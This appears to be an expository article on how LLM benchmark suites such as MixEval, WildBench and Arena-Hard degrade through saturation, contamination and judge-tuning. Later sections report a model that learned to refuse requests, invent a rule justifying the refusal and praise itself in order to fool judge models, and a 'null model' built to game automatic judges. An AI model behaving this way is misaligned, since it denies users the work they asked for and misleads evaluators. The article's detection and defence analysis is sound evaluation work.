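A suite that predicted arena ratings well in 2024 may predict them badly two years later, even if nobody has changed it. The best models may answer almost every question correctly or beat the baseline almost every time, which is called saturation. Copies of the questions may end up in training data, which is contamination. Developers may also train a model, on purpose or not, to produce whatever the judge rewards. These problems have different symptoms and remedies:

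| Problem | Typical sign in the scores | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models crowd together near the top | Harder questions or a stronger baseline |
| Contamination | A model does better on the suite than on new questions of the same kind | Questions that no model has seen |
| Tuning to the judge | A model does much better with the judge than with voters or an answer key | Human votes, and reading the answers |

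### When the best models reach the top of the scale

In spring 2024, three models led MixEval with scores less than a point apart: GPT-4 Turbo (88.8), Claude 3 Opus (88.1) and GPT-4o (87.9). Arena's voters rated GPT-4o highest of the three. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.7 points, so MixEval's scores no longer showed which model was best. The top score on MixEval-Hard was 64.7, which left more room for better models to score higher.

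In a suite that compares models with a baseline model, saturation depends on the baseline as well as the prompts. Suppose two models beat the baseline on 95% and 97% of 500 prompts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the better one is 92 rating points stronger and should win 63% of direct comparisons with the other. But the two-percentage-point gap in their scores has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the suite can't reliably show which is better. If the baseline were as strong as the weaker model, the scores would be 50% and 63%, and the 13-point gap would be about twice its margin of error.

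Recent scores on suites that use a judge are hard to interpret. LLM Stats, a site that collects reported scores, lists eight models on its *Wild Bench* page, led by Mistral Large 3 with 0.685. If this is a WB-Score divided by 100, the model's average grade was 8.4 out of 10, hardly above GPT-4o's 8.3 in 2024. Such a small improvement seems unlikely for a much newer model. The judge may rarely give grades above 8 or 9, or the newer result may come from a stricter judge.

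LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* lists 16 models with an average score of 0.661. The highest score, 0.862 for MiMo-V2-Flash, leaves some room for higher scores. But the site describes a suite of 500 prompts, while version 2.0 has 750 in two parts, so some scores may cover only one part. The baselines are also fairly small models from early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 probably beat them on most prompts, so the suite would distinguish those models mainly by the size of each win.

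### Evidence from 158 benchmarks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, measured how well benchmarks are aging. They collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and kept the 158 benchmarks with usable scores for at least three models. Their index combines three measures:

- **Discrimination** is high if many pairs of models differ by more than 2% of the observed range of scores, and if the middle 80% of scores are widely spread.
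- **Anti-saturation** is mostly the distance between the average score and 100%, with more weight on stronger models. A fifth of it comes from a forecast of the average 30 days ahead.
- **Impact** depends on how many models' reports include the benchmark, again with more weight on stronger models.

The three measures have similar weights:

index = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact

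For Arena-Hard, this gives 0.326 × 0.622 + 0.357 × 0.172 + 0.316 × 0.279 ≈ 0.35, which puts it 73rd of 158. The table compares it with some other benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult collection of expert questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with new problems every year:

| Benchmark | Rank | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Models with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
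| Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 0.661 | 0.630 | 56 |
| AIME 2024 | 18 | 0.852 | 0.209 | 33 |
| Arena-Hard | 73 | 0.622 | 0.172 | 13 |
| MMLU | 126 | 0.322 | 0.119 | 21 |
| GSM8K | 140 | 0.392 | 0.087 | 10 |
| AIME 2026 | 146 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 6 |

Arena-Hard's discrimination looks good, with 67 of the 78 pairs of models far enough apart to count. But the threshold is low. If the scores range over 40 points, a gap of 0.8 points counts, even though Arena-Hard's margins of error are two to three points. Its low anti-saturation reflects an average score of about 83%. A builder could lower that average to 50% by choosing a stronger baseline, without writing new prompts. The index also has only one row for Arena-Hard, so it may mix scores from two versions with different baselines.

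The AIME results show that new questions don't prevent saturation. Reported model scores averaged about 94% on the new 2026 problems, compared with 79% on the 2024 problems. The two averages cover different sets of models, and the newer models are presumably stronger. Replacing a suite's old prompts with new ones of the same difficulty may therefore fix contamination but leave the suite too easy.

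Many of MixEval's source tests have become outdated. Thirteen of the 18 appear in the index, and 11 of those rank 103rd or lower, including MMLU, DROP and HellaSwag. TriviaQA, which supplies almost a third of MixEval's questions, doesn't appear at all. A current model would probably score well above 88% on MixEval, with most of its errors on a small group of hard or faulty questions.

The index relies on scores that developers chose to publish, and developers are more likely to publish good ones. This could make benchmarks look more saturated than they are. The ranking of benchmarks seems fairly stable. When Zhu and colleagues added 16 models in June 2026, the new ranking of the benchmarks already in the index had a rank correlation of 0.985 with the old ranking.

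### What a new draw of MixEval changes

MixEval's main protection against contamination is that its builders can replace the questions in less than a minute, by drawing a new sample of web queries and matching it to the same public tests. To test this, Ni and colleagues made five versions and ran five models on each. On average, 85.05% of the questions in a pair of versions appeared in only one of the two.

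This does not mean that 85% of the questions in a new version are new. The percentage refers to all the questions in the two versions together. If each version has n different questions and k of them appear in both, the unique share is

R = (2n − 2k) / (2n − k)

With n = 4,000 and R = 0.8505, k is about 1,040, so 26% of one version's questions recur in the next. By the same formula, only 0.6% of the web queries recur. Questions recur more often because many different queries have the same closest match in the pool of test questions.

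Repeated draws gradually use up the pool. If every question were equally likely to be chosen, about 78% of the questions in a sixth version would already have appeared in at least one of the first five (1 − 0.74⁵). The actual share is probably lower, because popular questions recur more often than rare ones.

The models' scores varied little between versions, with an average standard deviation of 0.36 points. Random sampling alone would produce about 0.57 points, after allowing for the repeated questions. The smaller figure may be due to chance or to the similar mix of subjects in each version. Differences of this size can still change the order of models with close averages, such as Mistral-Small (80.57) and Claude 3 Haiku (80.32), so a developer should compare two models only on the same version.

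Stable scores are not evidence that redrawing removes contamination. If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the pool, it will have memorized about a fifth of each new version, and its score will be too high by roughly the same amount every time. Such memorization is possible because all the questions come from public tests that were already available to anyone training a model.

Redrawing the questions helps if a developer has trained on only one published version. If that training raised a model's score on that version by 20 points, only about 5 points would carry over to the next version, through the questions the two share.

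Ni and colleagues describe two other ways to update MixEval. The first is to collect web queries from a newer crawl, which keeps the topics current but still takes the questions from the old tests. The second is to add new benchmarks to the pool. Only the second brings in questions that can't be in existing models' training data, and it works only until later models are trained on those questions.

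### WildBench's withheld conversations

The public WildChat data leaves out the conversations used in WildBench. Lin and colleagues released a first version of the suite in March 2024 and a second in May, each based on a different stage of WildChat's collection.

Withholding the conversations from WildChat prevents accidental contamination through that dataset, but the tasks can still spread through WildBench itself because anyone who runs the suite needs a copy. Memorizing a task without an answer key helps a model less than memorizing a quiz question and its answer, but a developer can still generate many answers to the task, select the best with a judge model and train on those.

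Two versions of a benchmark built from the same source make contamination easier to detect. If a model ranks much higher on the old version than on the new one, while models released before both versions keep the same ranks, the old tasks may have been in that model's training data. The comparison is fair only if both versions have a similar mix of tasks and similar difficulty.

Adding new tasks also keeps a suite current as people change how they use models. Lin and colleagues link WildBench's long prompts to GPT-4-Turbo, whose 128,000-token context window let people paste in far more text. A suite built from older logs would have missed these requests. The 1,024-task version of WildBench that LLM Stats describes in 2026 still dates from May 2024.

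### Uninformative answers that win

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested an extreme case of tuning to the judge. Their "null model" ignores the query and gives the same useless answer every time, so human graders should never prefer it. Fixed answers that simply praised themselves failed, winning less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful ones imitated parts of the form that the judge receives, which confused it about what it was comparing. An automatic search then improved them further:

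| Suite | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented the null model's high score, because the search for its answer used questions from an unrelated public dataset. AlpacaEval's length correction even raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because its answer was short.

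Such a crude trick is easy to catch, because a program can check whether a model gives the same answer to different prompts, and anyone who reads two of the answers will notice. Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined developer could produce subtler cheats, but they don't demonstrate any in their experiments.

### A model that learned to fool judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later reported a subtler case that nobody had designed. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, first graded answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to reproduce these grades, then trained models such as Llama 3.1 8B to earn high grades from those judges. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models' answers.

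When the small judge graded without reasoning first, its grades for the trained model kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, which made the problem visible. With a small judge that reasoned before grading, the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which looked like real improvement.

The model had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that justified the refusal, and praise its own decision. This strategy also worked on Arena-Hard v2.0, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Llama 3.1 8B won around 90% of the creative writing comparisons with the baseline and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, even though a user who asked for a story would not have received one.

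Two common defenses against answers written to manipulate the grade failed. Liu and colleagues had added a rule and special formatting to the judge's instructions to block such answers. Using a second judge from the same company didn't help, because the same strategy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Agreement on ordinary answers was also a poor guide. After training, the small judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers, yet they produced very different models.

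Builders can look for such cases without knowing the trick in advance. A small model needs a closer look if it beats much larger ones when a judge scores the answers, but not on questions with known answers. Counting refusals would have exposed this one, and so would human votes on a few dozen of the model's answers. Those votes would have cost a few dollars at MixEval's estimate of five cents each.

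Most tuning is harder to classify. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, tuning on arena data doubled a model's Arena-Hard win rate, but it may also have made the model's answers more useful.

### Arena-Hard v2.0

LMSYS advertised frequent updates when it launched Arena-Hard. The main update came a year later, in spring 2025, with new prompts, judges and baselines:

| | First version | Version 2.0 |
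|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 hard prompts and 250 for creative writing |
| Usual judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 2.5, or GPT-4.1 as an alternative |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |

The creative writing prompts partly correct the first version's technical slant, but the hard prompts are still entirely technical by Yorke's count, with 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. A developer whose users mostly want help with letters or travel plans will learn little from either set of prompts.

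Scores from the two versions are not comparable. A model that beats the old baseline 85% of the time is about 300 rating points above it. If the new baseline is 250 points stronger than the old one, the same model will beat the new one only 57% of the time. If the prompts and judge stay the same, a builder could roughly correct for this by subtracting 250 points from the model's lead over the old baseline.

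No such correction exists for a new judge, because it rates different answers as better. Yorke measured how well judges agreed on version 2.0 with a form of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Two runs of GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.763, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 0.435.

A builder who changes the judge should run the new one on the stored answers of the old models. At Arena-Hard's original price of $20 per model, rejudging 20 models would cost $400. Publishing both sets of scores would show which models gained or lost because of the judge alone.

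The 98.6% correlation with human rankings also comes from the first version, but *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, and LLM Stats both cite it for version 2.0. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, version 2.0 with o3-mini as the baseline put only about 74% of model pairs in the same order as the arena. That study used DeepSeek-V3 instead of the official judges and a different set of models, so it doesn't prove that version 2.0 is worse, but it does show that the 98.6% figure can't be assumed to hold in a new setup.

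### Who still uses the suites

Of the three 2024 suites, only Arena-Hard appears in the Benchmark Health Index, which covers 117 models. Thirteen of those models report Arena-Hard scores, compared with 74 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 57 for SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems. WildBench and MixEval are absent, which suggests that fewer than three models had usable scores on either. Developers of leading models now seem to prefer tests with checkable answers or tasks for agents.

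Arena-Hard remains common in research on judges and training methods, but papers often change its procedure. *SPARD* uses only the creative writing prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its baseline is an OpenAI model it calls "GPT-01", probably o1. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has a judge grade each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language. Both papers call their test Arena-Hard v2.0, but their scores aren't comparable with each other or with the official leaderboard.

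The suite's own data has hardly changed since its release. In May 2026, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page still listed its last update as May 1, 2025. By then, Arena's visitors had written another year's worth of prompts, which BenchBuilder could have turned into a third version. Selecting the prompts is cheap, but each new version also needs a suitable baseline, fresh answers from every model on the leaderboard and a new check against human votes.
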